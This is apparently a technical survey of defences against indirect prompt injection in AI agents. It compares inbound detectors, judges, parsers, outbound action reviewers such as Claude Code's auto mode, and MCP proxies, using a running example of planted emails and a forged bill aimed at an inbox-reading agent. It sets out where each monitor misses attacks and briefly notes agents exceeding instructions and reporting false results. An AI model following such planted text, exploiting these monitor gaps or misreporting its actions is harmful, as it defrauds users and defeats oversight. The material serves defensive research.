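Most classifiers process a user's message and a tool result in the same way. Sheltron adds special tokens before the text to mark its role, trust level and source type. Its sample code replaces any of these tokens that appear in the scanned text, so an attacker can't forge a label by typing one.

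The source label has a large effect on false alarms. When Liu labelled tool results as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. But the correct label did not consistently improve Sheltron's ability to separate attacks from benign text. At a 1% false positive rate, detection rose from 92.3% to 95.2% on τ-bench but fell from 30.3% to 20.1% on AgentDojo. The label mostly lowered Sheltron's scores, and an operator could also have reduced false positives by raising the threshold.

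### Judges that also receive the user's request

A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to give a verdict. It needs no special training, and the developer can change what it looks for by rewriting the prompt.

Liu built two judges from open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each received the user's request, the name of the tool and up to 6,000 characters of the result. The prompt asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. It told the judge to answer no if the text only described a procedure or contained ordinary requests between people. A written yes or no would give no threshold to adjust, so Liu used the probabilities the model assigned to each word as its first token:

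score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

In the inbox example, such a judge can compare each email with the request to pay the electricity bill. The genuine bill fits that request, but the message telling the assistant to drop its task doesn't, so the judge would probably flag it. The polite request is harder to classify because, although it doesn't fit the user's task either, it looks exactly like an ordinary request between people, which the judge's prompt exempts. Without that exemption, the judge might flag every email in which a colleague asks for a document. The 6,000-character limit would also restrict the judge to about the first five emails.

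The wording of a judge's prompt may also explain which attacks it misses. On BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code, one of Liu's judges caught 69% of one group of code attacks and 61% of another at a 1% false positive rate. It caught only 1% of attacks that changed how the model answered the user's own question, for example by reversing the text. The prompt was about actions and tasks, while these attacks altered an answer. Liu tried only one prompt, so the experiment can't show how much different wording would have helped.

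Giving a detector the user's request helps only if the detector can compare the request with the text it scans. Sheltron has an undocumented option that accepts the request. When Liu used it, Sheltron's false positive rate rose from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench and to 26.0% on AgentDojo, perhaps because the detector had not been trained to use that input.

Judges usually take longer than small classifiers because their models are larger. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, timed fifteen safety models that generate their verdicts as text. The median time ranged from 14.3 milliseconds for their own model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 243 milliseconds for one with 8 billion. The four models with 8 billion parameters took from 63 to 243 milliseconds, so size was only part of the reason. Software settings also mattered, since their own model took 32.75 milliseconds in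 a different configuration. A judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict takes longer still, because it generates that reasoning one token at a time.

A judge is a language model like the agent, and it also has to read the planted text. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) warn in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that an attacker can address instructions to the judge as well.

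### DataSentinel's secret key

Some detectors test a text by checking whether a language model follows instructions planted in it. In *known-answer detection*, the scanner tells a separate language model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, then appends the tool result. If the model's output contains the string, the scanner passes the text. If the string is missing, the scanner treats this as a sign that the model followed an instruction in the text, and flags it. The attacker can't supply the string because it is random.

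An ordinary language model is unreliable for this test. It may resist the planted instruction and repeat the string, so the injection is missed, or it may fail to repeat the string after harmless text, which causes a false alarm. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the detection model to be *more* vulnerable to injections while still repeating the string after clean text.

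They set up the training as a game between an attacker and a defender. Let g be the detection model and f the model inside the application the scanner protects. Let x be a clean text and x′ a version containing an injection. L_key is low when g repeats the secret string, and L_attack is low when f carries out the attacker's task. Training tries to solve

min over g of { mean of max over x′ of [−L_key(g, x′) − α L_attack(f, x′)] + β × mean of L_key(g, x) }.

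The inner maximization represents the attacker, who looks for a text that makes f follow the injected instruction while g still repeats the string. The outer minimization represents the defender, who adjusts g so that it fails to repeat the string on injected texts but still repeats it on clean ones. The constants α and β set how much each goal counts.

Solving this exactly is impractical, so the researchers alternate between strengthening the attack and updating g. In each round, they pick a random task for the attacker and search for a short string that joins it to the clean texts and makes the attack harder to detect. They use the same string for every example in the round, so they only need to search once. Then they update g on the injected and clean texts. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.

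The scan itself requires a fairly large model, by default one with 7 billion parameters, to read the text and generate a short answer.

DataSentinel works less well when the attacker wants the same kind of task as the application's. If the application sorts messages into spam and genuine mail, a spammer can choose words that lead to the wrong answer without planting an instruction. The detection model then has no injected instruction to follow, so it repeats the string as usual.

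DataSentinel can also raise false alarms on legitimate instructions. Its detection model never receives the user's request, so an instruction that distracts the model can cause it to flag the text even if the agent needs that instruction. For example, it might flag the genuine electricity bill because the bill includes an instruction to pay. Liu and colleagues measured almost no false alarms, but their clean texts came from seven standard language datasets, for tasks such as sentiment analysis and summarization, where instructions to the reader are probably uncommon. Jia and colleagues included helpful instructions among their benign tool results, and DataSentinel's false positive rate ranged from zero in shopping applications to 48% in entertainment ones.

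### AlignSentinel's attention features

AlignSentinel, by the same research group, is designed to separate helpful instructions from harmful ones by measuring how a model relates the text to the user's request. It measures this through attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a new one. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models studied, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 weights for each pair of tokens.

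The scanner collects the attention weights from each token in the tool result to each token in the user's request. Jia and colleagues found that these weights were lower for text with a misaligned instruction than for other text. They tested two ways of classifying the text from the weights. One averages the weights over all token pairs and gives the averages to a small neural network. The other passes each pair's weights through part of that network before averaging, which keeps more detail and was generally more accurate. Both return a probability for each of three classes: misaligned, aligned and non-instruction.

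A version with only two classes, misaligned and everything else, did worse. Jia and colleagues explain that helpful and harmful instructions can have similar wording and produce similar attention patterns, so the detector learns the difference better when helpful instructions have their own class. Most of the remaining mistakes confused helpful instructions with plain information, which is harmless because the scanner lets both through.

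Error rates on tool results were close to zero, both in the researchers' own collection and in a separate benchmark called IHEval. The researchers' collection is a fairly easy test because GPT-4o wrote it, including the training examples.

The method could work less well on long text, because averaging could hide much of a planted sentence's effect. If the user's request has 20 tokens and the inbox has 3,000, there are 60,000 token pairs and about 61 million weights. A planted sentence of 30 tokens accounts for only 1% of those pairs. The method also needs access to a model's attention weights, which commercial services generally don't provide. A developer whose agent runs on such a service would have to run a second, open model for scanning.

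### AgentWatcher's written rules

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors become much less effective as the context grows, and that most give no understandable reason for a verdict. Its system narrows the context to a few short passages, then has a language model check them against written rules.

AgentWatcher runs when the agent proposes an action. It measures the attention from each action token to each token of the untrusted context, and averages this over all layers, heads and action tokens. It then slides a small window along the context, finds the position with the highest average attention, and keeps that window with some text on either side. It repeats this to collect several non-overlapping passages. Because each passage is centred on a point of high attention, a planted instruction is less likely to be cut in two than if the text were divided at fixed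 intervals.

A second model, the monitor, receives these passages along with the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. It writes a short explanation and a verdict. If it finds an injection, it also copies out the suspected instruction. The researchers trained the monitor on 20,000 examples, rewarding it for correct verdicts and accurate copies.

One AgentWatcher example closely resembles the inbox example. The user asked an agent to find and pay an electricity bill, and a planted message told the agent to send money elsewhere first. The agent's next tool call was harmless and only concerned a date, but the monitor still flagged the planted message. AgentWatcher thus runs at the same point as an outbound scan but, like an inbound scanner, checks whether the text contains an injection.

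One rule is that instructions are legitimate, and not injections, if the agent needs them to complete the user's task. Developers can add other rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor should not treat instructions in that email as an injection. Such a rule is only as safe as the source it exempts. In the inbox example, the user asked the agent to read the inbox, and a rule that exempted the whole inbox would also exempt the stranger's email.

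Both stages add computation, because the first model has to process the entire context to measure attention and the monitor has to write out its reasoning. The narrowing step can also cause a miss, because the monitor never receives a planted instruction outside the chosen passages.

### Passing on only what the agent needs

Another approach extracts the useful data and discards the rest, so the scanner doesn't have to recognise an attack. Yu and colleagues observe that tools often return far more than the agent needs. An agent looking up someone's email address may receive a full contact record, including a comments field where an attacker could easily plant text.

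The ParseData method works in two stages. When the agent decides to call a tool, a language model describes the expected data, including its format and limits. For example, a date might have to follow a set pattern, and an age might have to be between 0 and 120. After the tool returns its result, the model extracts the smallest set of data that fits this description, and the agent receives only that. A variant called ParseFull also gives the model the whole conversation, which can help a strong model but confuse a weak one.

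For the electricity bill, the description might list the supplier, the amount, the due date and the account number. The parser would return those four values from the genuine bill. Neither version of the planted request matches any item in that list, so the agent would receive neither, even though nothing had flagged them. A forged bill would also fit the description, so the parser might return it in place of the genuine bill, or return both.

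Parsing gives little protection when the agent needs free text. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the parser has to pass on the body of each email, including any planted sentence. Yu and colleagues designed CheckTool for this case. It gives the tool result to a language model and checks whether the model responds with a new tool call. If the model makes no call, CheckTool passes the text to the agent. Otherwise, it either rejects the text or tells the model which tool the text triggered and has it remove the passage responsible.

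Like DataSentinel, CheckTool tests how a model reacts to the text, and it makes similar mistakes. A legitimate bill may prompt the model to make a payment, and a message about a verification code may prompt it to search for the code. CheckTool would then remove an instruction the agent needs. It would also miss an injection that changes only the final answer, such as a hidden line in a CV asking for a good score, because changing the answer requires no tool call.

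The two methods can run in either order. On AgentDojo, both orders kept the average attack success rate below 1%, though the agents completed fewer tasks than with some weaker defences. ParseData adds two model calls to each tool call, and CheckTool adds one, or two if it has to clean the text, so using both adds three or four.

In ParseData, the language model that applies the format rules also reads the untrusted text. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes a stricter design for messages from outside agents. A language model converts each message into a fixed set of fields, and ordinary code then checks that every field has the right type and uses only permitted terms. The code replaces any free text with a meaningless identifier, so no planted sentence can reach the agent in readable form. This would suit a booking or a payment, where a few fixed fields contain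 everything the agent needs, but it wouldn't work for summarizing an email, because the agent needs to read the free text.

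## Scanning what the agent does, and joining the two checks

An outbound scan can stop an injection that every inbound scanner missed, because it checks what the injection makes the agent do. The stranger in the inbox example can word the planted request in many ways, but to get the bank statement, they need the agent to call the email tool with an outside address and the statement attached. That call looks much the same whatever wording led to it. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) tested an outbound scanner that mainly examines the structure of calls against three styles of planted instruction. The scanner blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of successful attacks, depending on the style.

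Outbound scanners also have less to check. Agent-Sentry skips calls that only retrieve data and checks those with lasting effects, such as sending or deleting an email. In the inbox example, that leaves one or two calls.

Few calls are harmful in themselves. For example, the user may have asked the agent to email a bank statement. An outbound scanner therefore has to compare each call with something else, such as the user's request or a record of where each argument came from.

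### Matching the call to the user's request

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a manual page for its guardrail library, describes a judge that compares each proposed tool call with the user's goal. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent proposes both a weather lookup and a money transfer to an unknown recipient. The judge returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that an action doesn't match the goal, and the developer sets the threshold for flagging it. The judge is supposed to allow clumsy actions and related steps that help with the task.

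The same judge checks the tool's result for data unrelated to the request, such as a bank balance in a weather report. This check works better for tools with narrow outputs than for a mail tool. If the user had asked only to pay the electricity bill, nine of the ten emails would count as unrelated.

OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic agent records, half of which contained misaligned actions. At a 1% false positive rate, the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, caught 98.6% of the misaligned records. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano caught none, despite an AUROC of 0.943. OpenAI describes only one misaligned action from this set, and it is blatant. The agent fetches the user's bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. High scores on such cases are weak evidence that the check would catch misaligned actions that resemble the task. The default model takes a median of 1.5 seconds per check, so checking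 both the call and the result would add about 30 seconds to a task with ten tool calls.

This judge would probably flag an attempt to forward the bank statement, but it would probably pass a payment to the account on a forged bill, because the user asked for a payment.

### Finding the text behind an unexpected call

A scanner could also compare each call with a plan made at the start of the task, but an agent often can't know which tools it will need until it has read some results. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter plan. Each time the agent produces a call, it also names one to three tools it may need next. In tests without an attack, these short plans scored 59% to 72% on the paper's measure of planning accuracy, compared with 10% to 16% for plans covering the whole task.

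ActGuard doesn't block a tool just because it is missing from the prediction. It looks for text that may have caused the surprise:

1. It cuts earlier tool results into chunks of 80 to 180 characters and selects the five closest in meaning to the proposed call.
2. It masks each of these chunks in turn and measures how the probability of the proposed tool changes.
3. A second language model, the verifier, receives the chunks that favoured the proposed tool, along with their neighbours, the user's request and the call. It decides which chunks contain an injection.
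4. ActGuard masks the confirmed injections, has the agent produce the call again, and audits the new call. It allows two such repairs per action.

The measurement in step 2 compares the proposed tool f with f′, the most probable of the predicted tools. If H is the user's request plus the history, and |f| is the number of tokens in the tool's name, the score of chunk s is

Δ(s) = (1/|f|) log [P(f | H) / P(f | H without s)] − (1/|f′|) log [P(f′ | H) / P(f′ | H without s)].

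Suppose both names are one token long. With the planted sentence in place, the email tool has a probability of 0.70 and the payment tool 0.20. Masking the sentence changes these to 0.05 and 0.80. The score is log 14 + log 4, or about 4.0. Masking the grocery receipt would barely change either probability, so its score would be near zero. Every chunk that scores above zero goes to the verifier. A small open model computes the probabilities, so the agent can run on a commercial model.

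An attacker may change only an account number or a web address in a call to an expected tool. For these calls, ActGuard therefore searches earlier results for the text of the arguments and sends the matching passages to the verifier. Removing this search raised the attack success rate on one group of tasks from 3.0% to 24.5%, a larger increase than removing any other part caused. For a payment on the forged bill, the search would find the bill, and the verifier would have to recognise an injection in a document that contains only ordinary payment details.

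### Tracing where each argument came from

Agent-Sentry records where each tool argument came from. It adds fields to every tool, which the agent uses to state whether a value came from the user's message or an earlier tool result, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The program removes these fields before running the tool. Agent-Sentry treats tools that return text from outsiders, such as received email, as untrusted sources, and the user's contacts list as trusted.

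An injected action normally has at least one argument from an untrusted source, but so does the payment of a genuine bill. Agent-Sentry separates them with three checks, and uses the later ones only when the earlier ones are inconclusive:

1. A small trained classifier scores the call on 17 features, such as which tools came before it and what share of its arguments came from untrusted sources. It allows calls with a score below 0.33 and blocks those at 0.66 or above.
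2. A lookup allows the call if its sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and came from a trusted source this time.
3. A judge receives the user's request, the call, the origin of each argument, a few earlier calls, and short excerpts of the untrusted text that supplied the values.

Sequeira and colleagues discuss a case much like the inbox example. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number the agent has never used. Neither the classifier nor the lookup can determine whether to allow the payment. The judge should allow it if the number comes from the bill's ordinary details, and block it if the number comes from an added line telling the reader to use a different account. They acknowledge that a fake invoice may get through if it looks just like a real one.

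On recorded agent runs that the researchers generated themselves, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacked runs, allowed 96.4% of benign ones, and used the judge for only 3.1% of actions. On runs from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, with no training on either, it blocked 90.9% of attacked runs but allowed only 64.4% of benign ones. One reason is that users in those benchmarks often tell the agent to read a file and pay the bill, so the recipient comes from the file and not from the user. In the researchers' own data, most users gave at least one such detail. The user in the inbox example gave none, so the genuine payment might trigger a false alarm.

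The origin labels come from an agent that may already be following the planted text, so they may be wrong. Agent-Sentry checks some of them, for example by searching untrusted results for a value that the agent labeled as coming from the user. These checks reduce but don't eliminate its dependence on the agent's labels.

### Searching arguments for secrets

A scanner can also search outgoing arguments for passwords, access keys and personal data. It then has to judge whether the data should be sent, because legitimate actions can include it. A payment needs the user's account number, for example, and the user may have asked the agent to email a bank statement to their accountant.

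The rules in *permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's manual for its coding agent Claude Code, therefore depend on the recipient and on what the user has authorised. The agent may not include sensitive details in content for other people or shared systems unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. The user must have named both the source and the destination before material from a sensitive store, such as a browser profile, can enter a code repository. Other rules block delayed or disguised leaks, such as a change to an automated script that would send out a secret when the script runs, or a link to a public sharing service whose web address contains the shared content.

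Such rules should stop the agent from sending the bank statement, however reasonable the stranger's email sounds, because the user never named that address. They don't protect against actions that reveal no information, such as deleting the inbox.

### Reading the model's internal state

The methods described so far use text that the agent has read or written. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) instead use the model's internal activity after it has finished reasoning and before it writes the tool call. Their readout is a weighted sum of the numbers representing this activity, averaged over five depths in the model. They trained it on pairs of simulated tasks that differed in a single fact, such as a line in a policy that permitted or forbade an action. The same action appeared in both versions, so recognising dangerous tools was not enough to tell them apart.

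This readout did no better than chance on AgentDojo's injections. With a threshold that flagged 10% of benign calls, it flagged 7% of injected calls by gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and 9% of those by Google's Gemma-4. AgentDojo's standard attack presents the planted instruction as a message from the user, and the models generally treated it as one, so their internal activity resembled that of an agent with permission.

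The researchers then refitted the readout on tool calls from 29 AgentDojo tasks, scoring each task with a readout fitted on the others. At the same 10% false positive rate, the readout flagged 89% of injected calls by gpt-oss and 88% of those by Gemma-4. The benign examples included calls by agents that had read an injection and ignored it, so the readout had to detect whether an agent had followed an injection, not just whether it had read one. But all the attacks used the same standard template.

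A 10% false positive rate would be too high if every flag stopped the task. Assuming independent errors, a task with ten calls would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. Instead, the system has the model rewrite the flagged call while adjusting the model's internal activity. On 68 other tasks, this lowered the attack success rate from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss and from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4. The attacks that still succeeded suggest that injected calls were easier to flag than to correct. The share of benign tasks completed barely changed.

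The readout takes less than 20 microseconds once the internal activity is available. A judge that read the agent's reasoning took 33 seconds per call and, on the researchers' own tasks, was about as accurate at the moment of the call, so the readout's main advantage is speed. The readout needs access to the model's internals, and Fayyazi and colleagues did not test it against agents trained to hide from it.

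### Checking final answers

Some injections cause harm without a tool call, for example by distorting a summary or adding a phishing link to the reply. Agent-Sentry excludes both from its scope because there is no call to intercept, and OpenAI's injection check covers only tool calls and their results.

The final-answer checks that OpenAI and Microsoft offer can search for secrets or suspicious links, because this requires only the answer. Checking whether a summary is accurate is harder, because the checker has to read the original emails, including the planted text, and then faces the same problem as an inbound scanner.

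Statements about the agent's own actions are easier to verify, because the program has a record of every call. Fayyazi and colleagues had a judge compare agents' final reports with such a record. About 90% of the reports it labelled false were false, and it found about 86% of the false ones. They used the judge to label research data, but the same comparison could confirm that an agent paid a bill it reported as paid.

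### Minimizer and Sanitizer

The two "firewalls" of Bhagwatkar and colleagues form the simplest of the joined designs. The outbound one is called the Minimizer and the inbound one the Sanitizer, and both are language models with fixed prompts. For a user task U, the procedure is:

1. The agent proposes a call to tool T with arguments I.
2. The Minimizer receives I, U and the tool's description, and returns reduced arguments I′.
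3. The program runs the tool with I′ and obtains the output O.
4. The Sanitizer receives O, U, the tool's name and I′, and returns a cleaned output O′.
5. The agent reads O′. It either proposes another call, which restarts the procedure at step 1, or gives its final answer.

This design needs no threshold because neither model outputs a verdict. It also has no way to block a tool call. If the agent tries to email the bank statement to the stranger, the Minimizer should remove the statement, but the program may still send the rest of the message. If the planted text tells the agent to delete the inbox, the arguments may contain no private data to remove, so the call may go through unchanged. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the Minimizer helped mainly against attempts to extract personal data. On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer alone brought attack success close to zero, so adding the Minimizer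 mostly reduced the number of tasks completed. Neither model checks the final answer before it goes to the user.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode can refuse an action. It is now the default starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions, and it works as follows:

1. Fixed rules decide the routine cases. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder generally run without further review.
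2. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, go to a classifier, which by default is the language model Claude Sonnet 5. Its fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the fast filter flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons before it decides. In Anthropic's tests, this second look reduced false positives on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through.
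4. If the classifier allows the action, the program runs the tool. A separate probe scans the result and adds a warning if it finds a likely injection.

If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes because it could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also removes tool results because planted text arrives in them, and it argues that the classifier rarely needs them. For example, if a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address, the classifier can reject the action without reading the file, because the user did not ask for the passwords to be posted.

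Anthropic also tested other combinations. When the classifier also received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a set of actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested.

The drawback of this design is that the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. In the inbox example, the classifier could not compare the account number in a payment with the one on the bill. Agent-Sentry keeps that information, but its judge has to read excerpts of untrusted text. Anthropic's manual page describes a partial remedy in Claude Code. A developer's program can attach a note to a tool result, and the classifier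 receives the note. A payment program could use the note to report that an account number matches last month's bill.

OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer receives relevant tool results as well as user messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. This lets it check where a job number came from, but planted text can also reach it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The figure was 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they considered many of the additional misses minor. In security testing, they also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The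 reviewer checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent otherwise works freely, so it never examines harm done inside. The two companies used different tests, so their figures can't show which design resists injection better.

#### Subagents

Auto mode checks a subagent's work at three points. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reviews the delegated task and can refuse it. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same rules and classifier as the main agent's. When it finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and its final report.

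If the classifier finds a problem in that last review, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. A subagent that followed planted text could therefore pass a false summary of the inbox to the main agent, and the defence would depend on the main agent heeding the warning. The classifier would still review any consequential action that the main agent then took.

### Proxies for MCP tools

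Auto mode is part of the agent's own program, but a proxy can add checks from outside. The proxy relays messages between an agent and its MCP servers, the programs that supply the agent's tools, so neither the agent nor the servers need to change. It is also well placed to check tool descriptions, which can influence the agent even if the agent never uses the tools.

#### SHIELDMCP

Yergattikar (2026), in *Securing the Tool Layer*, describes SHIELDMCP, a proxy that checks descriptions, arguments and results.

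The proxy compares each tool description with a stored fingerprint of the approved version and requires new approval if the text has changed. For an unfamiliar tool, it looks for hidden characters and for phrases that resemble instructions, and a small classifier scores the description. The proxy holds descriptions that score above 0.72 until a person reviews them. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the types and ranges of the arguments and searches them for database commands, shell commands and injections aimed at other models. When the result comes back, a classifier labels each token as information or instruction, and the proxy flags the instructions. It also marks the whole result as untrusted data.

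Finally, SHIELDMCP records which results feed into which later calls, and raises an alarm if a result leads to a call outside the agent's original plan. This is meant to catch chains of calls in which each call looks harmless on its own.

Yergattikar tested the proxy with 25 benign servers, 15 malicious servers, 487 attacks and five language models, running each attack three times per model. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the models.

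| Attack | No defence | Pattern rules | Judge | SHIELDMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in tool descriptions | 74.1% | 58.3% | 23.7% | 8.6% |
| Injection in tool results | 47.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Chains of harmless-looking calls | 91.3% | 84.7% | 42.1% | 14.2% |

The proxy added a median of 118 milliseconds per call, mostly spent scanning results. Agents completed 96.8% of 200 legitimate tasks with it and 98.5% without it. Many of the failures involved unusually wordy tool descriptions, which are hard to classify because legitimate descriptions also tell the model what to do. Three security engineers reviewed 50 alerts, and their few disagreements with the official labels were about such descriptions.

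These are large reductions, but the same person designed the attacks and the defence, and no attacker adapted to it. The comparison with the judge is also uneven, because the judge was set to classify tool results, while one group of attacks was in the descriptions.

#### mcp-context-protector

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* describes mcp-context-protector, a proxy that relies more on people. When a user installs a server, the proxy blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions from the agent until the user has read and approved them. It stores the approved text, and if an update adds a tool or changes a description, it blocks that tool until the user approves the new version. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. A server therefore can't get harmless descriptions approved and replace them later unnoticed.

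The user can also have a detector such as Meta's LlamaFirewall scan every tool result. The proxy quarantines flagged results, sends the agent an error message, and releases a result if the user judges the flag to be a false alarm.

Trail of Bits, a security company, points out two limitations. Users may start approving changes without reading them if a server updates often, so the company suggests that an organisation's security engineers review such servers centrally. And because the proxy is an MCP server, it doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't check whether a call serves the user's request. In the inbox example, it could scan the ten emails but couldn't detect that the user never asked anyone to send a bank statement. SHIELDMCP's alarm for unplanned calls has the same problem, since the proxy would have to get the agent's plan from outside the messages it relays.

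### When the two checks fail together

An inbound and an outbound scanner are most likely to fail independently when they use different information. Anthropic makes this argument for auto mode, where an injection has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to an action that the classifier labels both safe and requested. Because the classifier never receives the tool result, wording that gets past the probe has no direct effect on the classifier. This is plausible, but Anthropic's published tests measure the classifier alone and don't show how often one injection gets past both layers.

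The separation is also incomplete, because an agent may copy part of an attacker's email into the arguments of a tool call, which the outbound scanner then reads. Both checks are more likely to fail together if one model performs them, as in OpenAI's guardrail library, or if the outbound reviewer receives tool results, as in Codex.

Inbound and outbound scanners can miss the same attacks even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard to recognise at both points. The injections that pass an inbound scan are likely to read like a normal part of the task, and they probably lead to actions that look normal too. An outbound scanner may therefore miss a larger share of the attacks that reach it than of those in a general test.

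A vague request weakens both checks. If the user tells the agent to do whatever the accountant's email asks, an instruction in that email looks legitimate when the input is scanned, and the resulting action looks authorised when it is checked. Auto mode's errors suggest that authorisation is harder to judge than danger. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but overestimated what the user had authorised. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

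### The inbox example in auto mode

Auto mode is built for programming, but the same arrangement could protect the agent that reads the inbox and pays the bill. The call to the mail tool only reads data, so it runs without review. The probe scans the ten emails, adds a warning if it finds a likely injection, and passes everything to the agent. If the agent then proposes a payment or an outgoing email, the classifier compares that call with the user's request. The table shows the likely outcome for four kinds of planted text, assuming the agent is deceived despite any warning.

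| Planted text | Probe on the emails | What the agent does | Classifier on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to drop the task and forward the bank statement | Probably adds a warning | Tries to email the statement | Probably blocks it |
| A polite request for the bank statement | May miss it | Tries to email the statement | Probably blocks it |
| A forged electricity bill | Probably misses it | Pays the attacker's account | Probably allows it |
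| A false notice that the bill is already paid | May miss it | Tells the user that nothing is due | Has no action to check |

The second check helps with the polite request, because the classifier can block the email without recognising the injection. With the forged bill, neither check has the supplier's real account number. The program could supply the number, or it could ask the user to confirm any payment to a new account, though asking would also interrupt the first payment to every genuine supplier.

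## Tests of scanners on fixed collections of text

A researcher can test a scanner by running it on a collection of texts already labelled as injected or benign and counting its errors. No agent has to run, so it is easy to test many scanners on the same texts. Developers often choose a scanner based on published results from these tests.

Liu examined how well results on fixed collections of text predict what a scanner will do inside an agent. He ran fifteen detectors and two judges on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. He checked whether detectors that did well on one collection also did well on the others.

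### Making tool results with known labels

Liu obtained benign tool results by running the benchmarks' own correct tool calls with ordinary code, without a language model, and saved each result in the format an agent would receive. The simulated inboxes and databases contained no planted injections, so every result was benign.

To get injected results, he put one of AgentDojo's ready-made attack texts into every place in a task where an outsider could write, and ran the same calls again. He labelled a result injected if it differed from the one in the clean run, and benign if it was identical. In the inbox example, the stranger's email would change the mail tool's result but not the payment tool's confirmation.

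Liu had first tried to label each result by searching it for the planted text. AgentDojo adds line breaks to long passages when it formats a result, so the search never found one common attack, and all results containing it were labelled benign. A detector that caught the attack would have appeared to raise false alarms.

τ-bench has no places for attacks, so Liu added one. He appended instructions to the names of products, which a seller on an online marketplace could plausibly write. The instructions came from InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks on agents, which has 62 of them. For BIPIA, he used the benchmark's clean emails, tables and programming answers as benign items and inserted its attack texts at the start, middle or end to make injected ones. BIPIA's makers divide their attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu's main results use only the test half.

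| Test set | Benign items | Injected items |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, three attack templates | 585 | 432 |
| AgentDojo, five other templates | 975 | 720 |
| τ-bench | 1,533 | 584 |
| BIPIA | 1,200 | 2,435 |

The AgentDojo sets contain fewer distinct texts than results. Each attack template accounts for 195 benign and 144 injected results, which add up to the 339 results of the clean run. A benign result is by definition identical to its clean version, so the first set appears to contain 195 benign texts, each counted three times. The threshold that flags 1% of the benign results therefore depends on only one or two texts.

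The benign set omits the clean versions of the other 144 results, even though these are the ones an outsider can write to. Liu's rates imply that PIGuard flagged 100 of the 339 clean results, including 39 of the 195 that the attacks left unchanged. It must therefore have flagged about 61 of the other 144, or 42%, when they contained no attack. At the same threshold, it flagged 73.1% of the attacked versions. Much of that detection rate probably came from ordinary content that PIGuard would have flagged anyway.

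### Rankings on different collections

False positive rates on benign tool results ranged from zero to over 90% at the default thresholds. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo mostly did so on τ-bench too. Liu measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation for false positives was 0.67, so about five in six pairs kept their order.

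False positive rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted those on tool results. Protect AI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A developer who tested it on saved emails would expect few false alarms, but could get many once a mail tool returned those emails as structured records. Liu recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool results, which a developer can do before deployment because it requires no attacks.

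Detection rates carried over much less well. For seven of the fifteen detectors, the table shows the false positive rate at the default threshold and the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
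| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
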